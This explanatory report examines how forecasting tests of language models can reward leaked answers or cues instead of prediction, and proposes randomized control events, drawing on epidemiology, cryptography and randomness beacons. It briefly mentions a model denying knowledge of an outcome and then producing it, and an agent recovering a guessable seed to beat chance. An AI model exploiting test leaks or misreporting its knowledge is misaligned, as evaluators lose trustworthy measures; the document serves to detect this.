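# Randomized outcomes as negative controls in tests of prediction

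## How a prediction test can reward something other than prediction

In a prediction test, a forecaster answers questions about events, and the answers are compared with what happened. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical formula or, in much recent work, a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. A good score is supposed to mean that the forecaster worked something out about the future from evidence available beforehand. It can also mean that the forecaster had already seen the answer, or had picked up on some feature of the test that revealed it. One way to check is to add control events, each decided by a random draw with known probabilities, so that no forecaster can honestly predict the outcomes better than those probabilities allow.

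### Questions, forecasts and scores

A forecasting question specifies an event, a rule for deciding whether it happened, and a date on which to apply the rule. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule the resolution criterion. The question resolves when someone applies the rule and enters the result, usually "yes" or "no". *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" ForecastBench, a public test that compares language models with human forecasters, also includes questions built from a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

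Forecasters usually answer with a probability between 0 and 1, which is usually graded with the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the score is (*f* − *o*)², and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Counting right and wrong calls is not strictly proper. ForecastBench results now also appear on an easier-to-read scale, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

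A score is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of events of a given kind that turn out "yes". For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,427 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, and found that 2,851 (83%) had ended in "no". A program that always answers "no" is right on 83% of these questions. If it instead states a probability of 0.17 each time, its average Brier score is about 0.14. (For a forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b*, the expected score is *b*(1 − *b*).) That is far better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 0.5, even though it uses no information about any single event. Ye and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing a test set with 106 "yes" and 110 "no" outcomes.

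Such a program would even be well calibrated, since about 17% of the events to which it gives a 17% chance do happen. But a well-calibrated forecast can be uninformative. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which one will be chosen. They also show that the mix of questions can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others has an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but reduces the score on the even-odds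 questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, averaging about 0.1.

### Live tests, backtests and leakage

In a live test, forecasts are recorded before the outcomes exist, so no model can have read the answers. In ForecastBench, a live test set up by Karger and colleagues, the organizers release 1,000 questions every two weeks and give the teams that enter language models 24 hours to answer. They then wait between a week and ten years for the outcomes, depending on the question.

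This doesn't rule out every shortcut. While a question from a prediction market is still open, ForecastBench compares a forecast with the market's own crowd forecast from the day before. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can do very well on that comparison by repeating the current market price, without making any judgment of its own. They also note that a contestant who wants to win, and doesn't care about being right on average, can gamble on the outcome of one big uncertain event. If many questions depend on a presidential election, treating one candidate's victory as certain gives about an even chance of an excellent score, and the contestants who guessed right appear at the top of the leaderboard.

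The bigger drawback of live tests is the wait for outcomes, so researchers often use a backtest instead. They pick a past date, ask the model to answer as if it were that date, and immediately grade its answers against events that have since resolved. This costs little money, and old prediction markets provide human forecasts from the same day for comparison. But a backtest relies on the model having no information from after the chosen date, and there are at least two ways a model can get some.

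A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model asked today for the winner of the 2022 football World Cup. It names Argentina with near-certainty because its training data include reports written after the final. A model can also find outcomes through search. Many forecasting systems look up news before they answer, and the researcher restricts the search to pages from before the supposed date of the forecast, but the dates on web pages are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One page in the results was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize.

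Both are cases of leakage, in which information about an outcome reaches the forecaster by a route that would not exist in a genuine forecast. The standard protection against leakage through training is to use questions that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training data are meant to end. But developers publish that date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and later rounds of training can bring in newer material. Paleka and colleagues regard the cutoff as a guideline rather than a guarantee. In their example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They do not call this proof, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model may have guessed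 the day.

Asking a model whether it already knows an outcome is not a reliable check. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtests, includes a case in which GPT-5 denied knowing a past outcome and then produced the correct value.

Leakage is also hard to detect from the scores. A model legitimately has more information about the months just before its cutoff than about the months long after it, so better results on older questions don't by themselves show leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves that a tester cannot distinguish leakage from skill or from this advantage using forecasts and outcomes alone, and needs some reference from outside the ordinary backtest.

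### Cues, and the horse Clever Hans

A forecaster can also do well without knowing the outcome or forecasting it, by following a cue, which is a feature of the test situation that correlates with the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a backtest run in 2025 with a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could not yet be "yes" in 2025. A forecaster who knows the date of the test, and knows that the testers already have the answer, can deduce that it is "no" without any news about the Queen. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, can be answered in a similar way.

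The wording of a question can also reward something other than prediction. When researchers write questions after the fact from news reports, they tend to ask about things that happened, and in more detail than anyone would have thought of beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers, which are simple programs that sort items into groups and can't plausibly understand world affairs, reached over 80% accuracy on one set of such yes-or-no questions.

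The classic case of cue-following is a horse called Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do sums, read, tell the date and recognize musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people under the psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (1911), by Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the performance.

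Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numbers for the horse to tap out. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 when only the horse could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human present knew the total. Hans got 3 of these 31 problems right, but 29 when they repeated each problem with both men knowing the total. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

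Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, people bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they had in mind, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Some suggested that the questioner might be reacting to the horse instead, so Pfungst had two observers time the movements with stop-watches, one watching the questioner and the other the horse. When Pfungst was the questioner, his head moved first in at least 92% of the tests in every series. Pfungst admits that the timings were much less clear with von Osten, and the case against Hans rests more on the tests with blinders and unknown answers than on the timings.

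Hans answered questions whose answers already existed, so he was not forecasting, but his test closely resembles a backtest. In both, somebody already has the answers, and honest people can reveal them without noticing. Pfungst removed the cue and left the task unchanged, so a horse that could really add would still have passed. Control events instead remove anything that skill could predict, and they are meant to leave the cues and leaks in place.

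### Where people look for predictions

Stated probabilities are the easiest predictions to grade, but an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps, may also reveal an expectation by what it does. An anticipatory action is one that a system takes before an event and that would make sense only if the system expected the event. Suppose that an agent looks after a company's computers in a simulation and copies the important files to a safe place shortly before each simulated breakdown. Suppose also that the simulation program happens to slow the network for a few seconds while it prepares each breakdown. The agent may have foreseen the breakdowns, or it may only be responding to the slowdown, much as Hans responded to movements of the questioner's head. It therefore matters a great deal in what order the events occurred and what else happened just before the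 action.

Researchers also look for predictions in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from those numbers. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews such work on game-playing programs, including a chess network in which probes detected the best moves up to three half-moves ahead. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied probes to language models that forecast real events. The probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than the models' written answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers made a model answer before writing any reasoning and found that its forecast was already largely settled.

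I see little reason to treat such internal evidence as harder to fake, because if the wording of a question gives away its outcome, a probe trained on outcomes can learn to detect the wording.

Sarfati and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their probes read the model's activity while it reasoned in writing, and the written reasoning sometimes already contained the answer, so they also tracked sets of cases with these giveaways removed. Even without a giveaway, a model's activity can contain information about a later event without being a prediction of it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes between a model that prepares information for later words and one whose work on the current word happens to be useful later. The study found mostly the second kind of processing in small models, and more preparation in larger ones.

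### A backtest with 400 control events

The rest of this report uses one example. A researcher backtests a language model on real questions, meaning questions about events that information and skill could help to predict, and mixes in 400 control events. Each control event has two equally likely outcomes, decided by a separate random draw. For every event, the model states a probability and picks the outcome it thinks likelier, so the researcher can calculate both a Brier score and a hit rate. The chance level is the best that someone who knows how the draws work, but not their results, can expect on the control events. That is 200 hits out of 400, whatever they pick, and a Brier score of 0.25, from always stating 0.5.

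A hit rate well above 50% on those 400 events would suggest that information about the outcomes had reached the model, that the draws were flawed, or that the researcher had made a mistake in the analysis. Forecasting skill would not explain it, because nothing known before a fair draw helps predict its outcome.

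## Negative-control outcomes in epidemiology, and what randomization adds

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use a similar check. They often work from medical records, where people who took a drug or vaccine may differ in many ways from people who didn't. To see whether these differences distort a result, they look at an outcome the treatment could not have changed. If the treated people did better on that outcome too, the treatment cannot be the reason.

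### From the laboratory bench to medical records

Negative controls come from laboratory experiments. A biologist who tests whether a chemical kills bacteria also prepares a dish without the chemical. If the bacteria in that dish die as well, something else in the procedure is killing them. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that experimenters may leave out or neutralize the key ingredient, or measure an outcome that the treatment doesn't affect. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) brought this practice to observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without deciding who gets which treatment. Economists and political scientists call similar checks placebo tests, although they have no agreed definition of the term, according to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential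 Outcomes Framework*.

Epidemiologists use the word exposure for the treatment, habit or condition whose effect they are studying. A confounder is a factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome, as general health affects both who gets a vaccine and who dies. Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions for a negative-control outcome, which Bots and colleagues restate:

1. It has no causal link with the exposure. The exposure must not affect it, either directly or indirectly.
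2. It shares its bias structure with the outcome of interest. The confounders or other sources of bias that could create a false association between the exposure and the outcome of interest must also be able to create one between the exposure and the control outcome.

If the exposure does affect the control outcome, an association between them may be perfectly real. If the two outcomes don't share their sources of bias, finding no association with the control outcome gives no information about the result that the researchers want to check. (Researchers can also keep the outcome and swap in an exposure that could not cause it, which makes a negative-control exposure.)

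### Influenza vaccination before the influenza season

Many observational studies had found that older people who got the influenza vaccine were much less likely to die or go to hospital during the influenza season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2005) examined whether differences in health between the two groups could explain this. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the groups before, during and after influenza seasons. The vaccine can protect people from influenza only while the virus is circulating, so it should make little difference to deaths or hospital admissions before the season starts.

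The table gives their relative risks, meaning the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.39 means vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk.

| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalization for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

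Vaccinated people had their largest advantage when the vaccine had nothing to protect them from. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods instead of removing the bias.

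This control meets both conditions unusually well because it uses the same outcomes in the same people and changes only the time of year. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) recommend controls of this type because whatever affects the chance that a doctor finds and records the outcome is the same in both periods.

But the difference in health between the groups, and with it the bias, probably shrank over the months. If the bias had been as strong during the season as before it, the figure of 0.56 would mean that the vaccine had raised the risk of death by about 44% (0.56/0.39 ≈ 1.44), which is hardly plausible. The figure of 0.56 lies about halfway between 0.39 and 0.74, so a steadily fading bias could produce it even if the vaccine prevented no deaths. This arithmetic is rough and doesn't show that the vaccine fails to work. NBC New York's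 *Flu Vaccine* reported that Lisa Jackson, who led the study, still advised older people to get the vaccine.

### Detecting a bias and correcting for it

To detect bias, researchers usually repeat the main analysis with the control outcome in place of the outcome of interest. They can also use the control to compare different analyses of the same data. Davies, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls*, studied patients whose doctors had prescribed either varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, or nicotine replacement. The varenicline patients were healthier to begin with; 3.8% had a diagnosis of depression in the previous year, against 6.5% of the nicotine replacement patients. In a conventional regression, the varenicline patients seemed less likely to get a urinary tract infection, which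 the drug is unlikely to affect.

Davies and colleagues then tried an analysis based on which drug each doctor had prescribed to earlier patients, reasoning that a doctor's habits are largely unrelated to the next patient's health. The apparent protection against infections largely disappeared. They took this as a sign that the conventional analysis was confounded and the one based on doctors' habits was not. But the second analysis is also less precise, so a small bias would be harder to detect.

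Michael Jackson, who co-wrote the 2005 vaccine study, later used the weeks before the influenza season to check an adjustment for frailty. MDedge reported that vaccinated people at first seemed to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia in those weeks. When Jackson and his colleagues accounted for who was frail or sick, they found essentially no effect before the season.

Researchers can also use a control to estimate the size of the bias and remove it. *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations* covers members of a Californian health plan aged 50 and over, who had about 68,000 hospitalizations for pneumonia between 1997 and 2008. Here too, vaccinated people had a lower risk before the influenza season began. The researchers measured how much this difference grew when influenza arrived, and concluded that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of hospitalizations for pneumonia and influenza among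 people aged 65 and over. They found no significant effect on hospitalization for trauma. This correction can be wrong if the bias changes over time. If the bias fades during the season, subtracting the pre-season difference removes too much and makes the vaccine look less effective than it is.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that researchers can't generally assume a bias of the same size, or even in the same direction, for the control outcome and the outcome of interest. They review several methods that do without this assumption. One of them, by Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, uses the outcome that a person would have had without the exposure as a stand-in for hidden traits such as frailty. Let *A* be the exposure, *Y* the outcome of interest, *Z* the control outcome, and *θ* the effect on *Y* of one unit of exposure. Without the exposure, a person's outcome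 would have been *Y* − *θA*. Suppose that this quantity captures everything that connects *A* with *Z*. The average value of *Z* then depends on *A* and *Y* only through *Y* − *θA*:

average *Z* = *β*₀ + *β*₂(*Y* − *θA*)

A researcher can't calculate *Y* − *θA* without knowing *θ*, but can fit an ordinary regression of *Z* on *A* and *Y*:

average *Z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*Y*

The two equations agree only if *β*₁ = −*β*₂*θ*, so the effect is *θ* = −*β*₁/*β*₂ if *β*₂ is not zero. This version of the method assumes that the exposure has the same effect on everyone. In an example by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, the error in the estimated average effect grew in proportion to the variance of the effect across people.

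### Schuemie's calibration of p-values

The statistician Martijn Schuemie and his colleagues use many negative controls at once. Schuemie's chapter *Method Validity*, written for the health-data research network OHDSI, describes controls as research questions with known answers. If a method often finds effects where there are none, its new findings deserve less trust.

An ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the exposure has no effect and the study has no bias. Schuemie and colleagues drop the assumption of no bias. They run their analysis on many exposures that don't cause the outcome, fit a normal distribution to the estimates, and compare the estimate for the exposure being studied with that distribution. They used 37 control exposures in a study of the drug isoniazid and liver injury, and 67 in a study of certain antidepressants and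 bleeding in the gut.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study finds a relative risk of 1.5 for a new drug. Its natural logarithm, *y*, is 0.405, and suppose that the standard error, *s*, is 0.15. The ordinary test divides 0.405 by 0.15 to get 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. Now suppose that the estimates for the control exposures center on a relative risk of 1.2 instead of 1. On the logarithmic scale their mean, *μ*, is 0.182, and suppose that their standard deviation, *σ*, is 0.20 after allowing for sampling error. The calibrated test uses

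*z* = (*y* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²) = (0.405 − 0.182) / 0.25 ≈ 0.9

The p-value rises to about 0.37, and the finding no longer stands out from the false effects that the method produces anyway.

Schuemie and colleagues assume that a large enough pool of controls will represent the relevant biases, rather than requiring each control to share the bias structure of the exposure under study. Bots and colleagues note that nobody can verify this assumption, and that calibration works best when the controls do share that bias structure. Calibration that reduces false positives will also miss more real effects.

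The 400 control events in the backtest described earlier together produce a single estimate of how far the model beats chance, because each event gives only one forecast to compare with one outcome. They are therefore not 400 controls in Schuemie's sense, since each of his controls produces its own estimate of the bias.

### Choosing a control, and how the choice can fail

Epidemiologists have to argue that the exposure doesn't affect the control outcome. For a drug, Bots and colleagues list evidence such as a product label that doesn't mention the outcome as a side effect, large studies that found no association, and a lack of convincing case reports. It is harder to argue that the bias structure is shared, and researchers often don't try. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. The researchers did not specify the type of bias they wanted to address in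 43.5% of the papers, and they explained why the control should share it in only 4.3%, or about eight papers. Under the guidance, researchers should state in advance which bias they expect, in which direction, and what they will count as a null result.

A check is sensitive if it gives a positive result when the fault is present, and specific if it gives a negative result when the fault is absent. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls may be neither sensitive nor specific. For example, two biases can cancel out and go undetected, or the control may pick up a different bias from the one the researchers were testing for.

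Núñez and Matthews describe a negative control that lacked sensitivity in a study of patients with kidney disease and high blood potassium. Some patients stopped taking a drug that raises potassium, while others continued. High potassium rarely causes symptoms, so doctors find it through blood tests, and they probably tested the patients who continued more often. More testing would find more cases even if the drug made no difference. The researchers used bone fractures as their negative-control outcome, but people with a fracture usually need emergency care, however often their doctors test their blood. Similar fracture numbers in both groups therefore could not rule out a bias from blood testing. Núñez and Matthews suggest cholesterol or liver tests as better controls, because doctors would probably order them for the same patients.

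Specificity can fail because the exposure affects the control outcome. Imran, Puig‐Barbera and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine*, compared three influenza vaccines in about 4.3 million Americans aged 65 and over, using hospitalization for injury or trauma as a negative control. People who got a vaccine with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response had fewer hospital stays involving an injury than people who got a standard vaccine. That could reflect bias. However, other research had indicated that older people hospitalized with influenza may be more likely to have a serious injury afterwards, so a better vaccine might really prevent some injuries.

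Imran and colleagues then added seven other controls, including hospitalizations for appendicitis, cataracts and nail disorders, and most of the estimates showed no significant difference. I find this only mildly reassuring, because most of these hospitalizations were very rare, which makes a small bias hard to detect, and because two of the researchers worked for the vaccine's manufacturer.

### Control events in a prediction test

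In a prediction test, the researcher wants to measure how skill and legitimate information affect forecasts, without bias from leakage or cues. Lipsitch's conditions require that skill and legitimate information can't help anyone forecast the control event, and that any leak or cue that could raise the score on the real questions could also raise it on the control event.

When a researcher decides an event by tossing a fair coin, the design rules out a causal link. Epidemiologists instead have to argue that, for example, a vaccine can't prevent injuries, and later evidence may prove them wrong.

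Researchers in a medical trial randomize who gets the treatment so that the groups don't differ systematically at the start, whereas in a prediction test they randomize the outcome so that there is nothing to forecast. Neither kind of randomization prevents every bias. Núñez and Matthews discuss a randomized trial of surgical masks in which participants reported their own symptoms after 14 days. The participants knew which group they were in, and those with masks may have been less inclined to blame a vague symptom on an infection.

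Randomizing the control events doesn't give them the same leaks as the real questions. Suppose that the researcher in the example backtest lets the model search the web. Some pages have the wrong dates, so the model finds reports of what happened and gets 85% of the real questions right. The researcher decides the 400 control events by tossing a coin at home and writes the results in a paper notebook. No web page mentions them, so the model gets about 200 right, as it would if the search tool had no leak. The coin is fair and the analysis is correct, but these control events can't be used to detect the leak, for the same reason that the fractures were a weak control in the potassium study.

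The researcher therefore has to create the shared bias, by working out how the answers to the real questions might reach the model and exposing the control results in the same way. The match may be only partial. If one file on the researcher's computer holds both sets of answers, control events can reveal a leak from that file, but they can't reveal that the model learned the real outcomes during training, because the results of the coin tosses were never in the training data. A mismatch can also produce a false alarm. If the researcher accidentally includes the control results in the instructions to the model but keeps the real answers hidden, the model will beat chance on the control events even though leaked answers didn't inflate its score on the real questions.

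It is also tempting to use the control events to correct the score on the real questions. Suppose that the model gets 260 of the 400 control events right, which is 65%, and 80% of a set of real questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes. Subtracting the 15 points above chance would put its true accuracy at 65%. But suppose that the model sees some of the answers and has to guess or forecast the rest. On the control events, it must have seen about 30% of the answers, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If *q* is the share of real answers that it saw and *a* is its accuracy on the other real questions, then

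*q* + (1 − *q*)*a* = 0.80

If it also saw 30% of the real answers, its accuracy on the rest was about 71%. If it saw none, its accuracy was 80%, and if it saw 60%, its accuracy on the rest was 50%, no better than guessing. The score on the control events is 65% in all three cases.

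## What makes an event unpredictable by construction

Control events work only if no legitimate forecaster can do better than the odds of the draw. A coin toss held after forecasts are submitted meets this requirement, but many events that look equally unpredictable do not. Even a fair draw fails as a control if someone can choose which results count.

### The definition

Let *L* stand for everything a legitimate forecaster could know when the forecast is due. That includes the news, the wording of the question, the rules of the draw and any earlier results that the researcher has already announced. An event is unpredictable by construction if it has a known probability *p* of turning out "yes", and nothing in *L* changes that probability:

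P(yes | *L*) = *p*

Next year's inflation rate is hard to forecast, but it isn't unpredictable by construction, because a good economist will do better than a bad one. The weather three weeks from now is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in today's atmosphere grow into large ones, but a forecaster who knows the climate can still give useful odds, and better measurements might improve them. The number of baptisms in a certain village in 1911 is obscure, but the parish register records it and a historian could make a good estimate.

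An invented event can also be predictable. If a researcher makes up a chess tournament and decides who won it, no newspaper will have reported the result, but people and language models make such choices in patterns that a forecaster can learn.

The probability also has to be known. Nobody can say how a drawing pin will land on a given toss, but someone who has watched it land a thousand times knows roughly how often it ends up on its back. If the researcher assumes a probability of one half, that person can beat the supposed chance level without any leak.

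A coin toss obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who measured the throw precisely enough could in principle calculate the result. The toss still meets the definition if the forecast is due before the throw, because the definition depends on the information available at the deadline, not on whether anything in nature is truly random.

### Guessing probability and min-entropy

Cryptographers describe unpredictability by the guessing probability, which is the chance that the best possible guess is right. For someone with no other information, this is the probability of the likeliest outcome, *p*max. Min-entropy expresses the same quantity in bits:

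*H*min = −log₂(*p*max)

| Draw | Guessing probability | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Event with a 0.3 chance of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.51 bits |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Fair six-sided die | 0.167 | 2.58 bits |
| Complete list of 400 fair coin tosses | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 400 bits |

The better-known Shannon entropy measures average unpredictability, so it can overstate how hard an outcome is to guess. Suppose a program picks the same winner half the time and otherwise draws evenly from 1,024 other names. Its Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the same as for an even draw from 64 names. But anyone who always guesses the usual winner is right half the time, so the min-entropy is only 1 bit.

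If the forecaster has side information *B* about an outcome *A*, the guessing probability becomes the average success rate of the best guess based on *B*. *Reductions to IID in Device-independent Quantum Information Processing* (2018) gives the formula *H*min(*A*|*B*) = −log *p*guess(*A*|*B*). König, Renner and Schaffner proved in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) that this connection also holds when the side information is stored in a quantum system. In the earlier example, a leak that revealed 30% of the control results raised the hit rate to 65%, which lowered the min-entropy of each event from 1 bit to about 0.62.

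Legitimate information must therefore leave the min-entropy of a control event unchanged, but this condition isn't sufficient for events with uneven odds. Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of "yes", and a hint changes that chance to 0.1 in half of all cases and to 0.5 in the other half. "No" is still at least as good a guess as "yes" in every case, and it is still right 70% of the time, so the min-entropy stays the same. But the hint improves probability forecasts, because a forecaster who uses it to state 0.1 or 0.5 lowers their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. With even odds, any hint that moves the probability away from 0.5 also improves the best guess. That is one reason to prefer even odds when the researcher wants to count hits.

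### Pseudorandom numbers and the next-bit test

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long sequence from a much shorter number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence, so the results are not unpredictable in the strict sense. If the seed has 256 bits, 400 simulated coin tosses have a combined min-entropy of at most 256 bits, because there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences.

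Nobody can search through 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so cryptographers use a weaker definition of unpredictability. In the next-bit test, a predictor is given the first *i* bits of the sequence, but not the seed, and must guess the next bit. The generator passes if, for every *i*, no predictor with a realistic amount of computing power can be right noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test also passes every other statistical test that a computer can run efficiently.

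Cryptographers can't prove outright that a pseudorandom generator is unpredictable, so they show that predicting its output would be as hard as solving a well-known problem. For the Blum–Micali generator, any efficient way of predicting the next bit would give an efficient way of computing discrete logarithms, a problem with no known efficient solution on ordinary computers.

Some widely used random number generators are predictable. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default, is fine for most simulations, but a program given 624 of its 32-bit outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. A good generator is also predictable if its seed can be guessed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an AI agent that can run code and has the first 50 results could try them all. It might well start with 42, which programmers often use as a seed so that others can repeat their work.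 The agent would then beat chance without any leak, by calculating the outcomes from legitimate information.

### Physical noise

Radioactive decay, radio static and the detection of single photons provide randomness that doesn't come from a seed, but the raw measurements are often biased. John von Neumann suggested a remedy that works even if nobody knows the size of the bias. His method tosses a coin twice, counts heads-then-tails as "yes" and tails-then-heads as "no", and starts again if both tosses give the same result. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so they are equally likely. The tosses must be independent and the bias must stay constant.

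Modern operating systems combine both approaches by using physical noise as a long, secret seed for a generator that cryptographers believe passes the next-bit test. This is a sensible source for private draws on a researcher's own computer, but outsiders can't tell whether the researcher kept the first set of results or ran the program several times and picked a favorite.

### Randomness beacons

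A randomness beacon is a public service that issues new random numbers at regular intervals. Everyone sees the same numbers, and nobody is supposed to know them in advance. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a beacon since 2013, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public randomness could help audit voting machines.

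The NIST beacon issues a pulse containing 512 random bits every 60 seconds. The format, which Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, describe, has 21 fields. Several of them rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It is practically impossible to find two different files with the same fingerprint. The most important features are these:

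- **Fresh randomness.** The beacon combines the output of at least two random number generators. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, one generator in its own beacon works by detecting photons.
- **Time stamp and signature.** Each pulse has a time stamp and a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key.
- **Hash chain.** Each pulse contains the fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an old pulse would alter its fingerprint and break the link to the next.
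- **Pre-commitment.** Each pulse also contains the fingerprint of a random value that the beacon will reveal in the next pulse. The operator therefore has to choose that value before seeing what other beacons reveal. Users can combine two beacons, and the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is honest.

Outsiders can check the signatures and the chain, but they can't see whether the numbers came from proper generators or whether someone looked at them early. Kelsey and colleagues call guarantees on these points "promises". The operator can make early calculation harder by occasionally including an unpredictable value from outside. Later pulses depend on that value, so nobody could have calculated them before it was known. The reference document is still a draft, which NIST was continuing to develop in January 2025, according to its planning note.

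Another beacon, drand, spreads trust across many organizations. Each runs a server that holds one share of a secret key. In every round, the servers use their shares to produce partial signatures. Any large enough group of these combines into the same full signature, which determines the random number. *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) reports that drand has 20 servers, 11 of which must sign, and outputs 256 bits every 30 seconds. The drand project has also launched two networks that issue a number every three seconds.

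The shared key already determines all of drand's future numbers, so they are unpredictable only because they are too hard to compute without it. If the operators of 11 servers conspired, they could calculate the numbers as far ahead as they liked, but they could not change them. With NIST, users have to trust a single operator, but each pulse is supposed to contain fresh randomness.

### Turning a future pulse into an event with probability 0.3

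Suppose that a researcher wants an event with a 0.3 chance of "yes", to be decided at noon UTC on 1 December 2026. Before collecting forecasts, the researcher publishes this rule:

1. Take the output value of the NIST pulse with that time stamp.
2. Read its 512 bits as a whole number.
3. Divide by 10. The event happens if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

The remainder is the number's last decimal digit, and three of the ten possible digits give "yes". The probability of "yes" is slightly above 0.3 because 2⁵¹² is not a multiple of 10. Dividing it by 10 leaves 6, so each digit from 0 to 5 ends one more of the possible numbers than each digit from 6 to 9. The excess is 1.2/2⁵¹², or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, which no test could detect.

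Applying this rule to the same pulse for 400 events would give them all the same outcome. Kelsey and colleagues recommend hashing the pulse together with the fingerprint of the published rules to get a seed. Hashing the seed with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on then gives a separate value for each event.

They also recommend specifying everything beforehand, including the beacon, the exact time, the program and what to do if the pulse is missing. Otherwise the researcher could try several pulses and use a convenient one. With ten pulses to choose from, the chance that at least one gives "yes" is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If nobody publishes the plan in advance, they suggest defaulting to noon UTC, preferably on the first day of the month, so that any other choice needs an explanation.

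A beacon works well for a later draw, in which the researcher records the forecast before the beacon generates the random outcome. It can't provide a secret answer by itself, because everyone can read a pulse once it appears. NIST warns users never to treat its beacon's numbers as secret keys.

### Commit and reveal

In a backtest, the researcher may prefer a sealed draw, which means drawing the outcomes before any forecasts are made and keeping those outcomes with the answers to the real questions. To assure outsiders that nobody changed the outcomes after seeing the forecasts, the researcher can make a commitment by publishing a fingerprint of each outcome at the start and the outcome itself at the end. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprints and check that they match.

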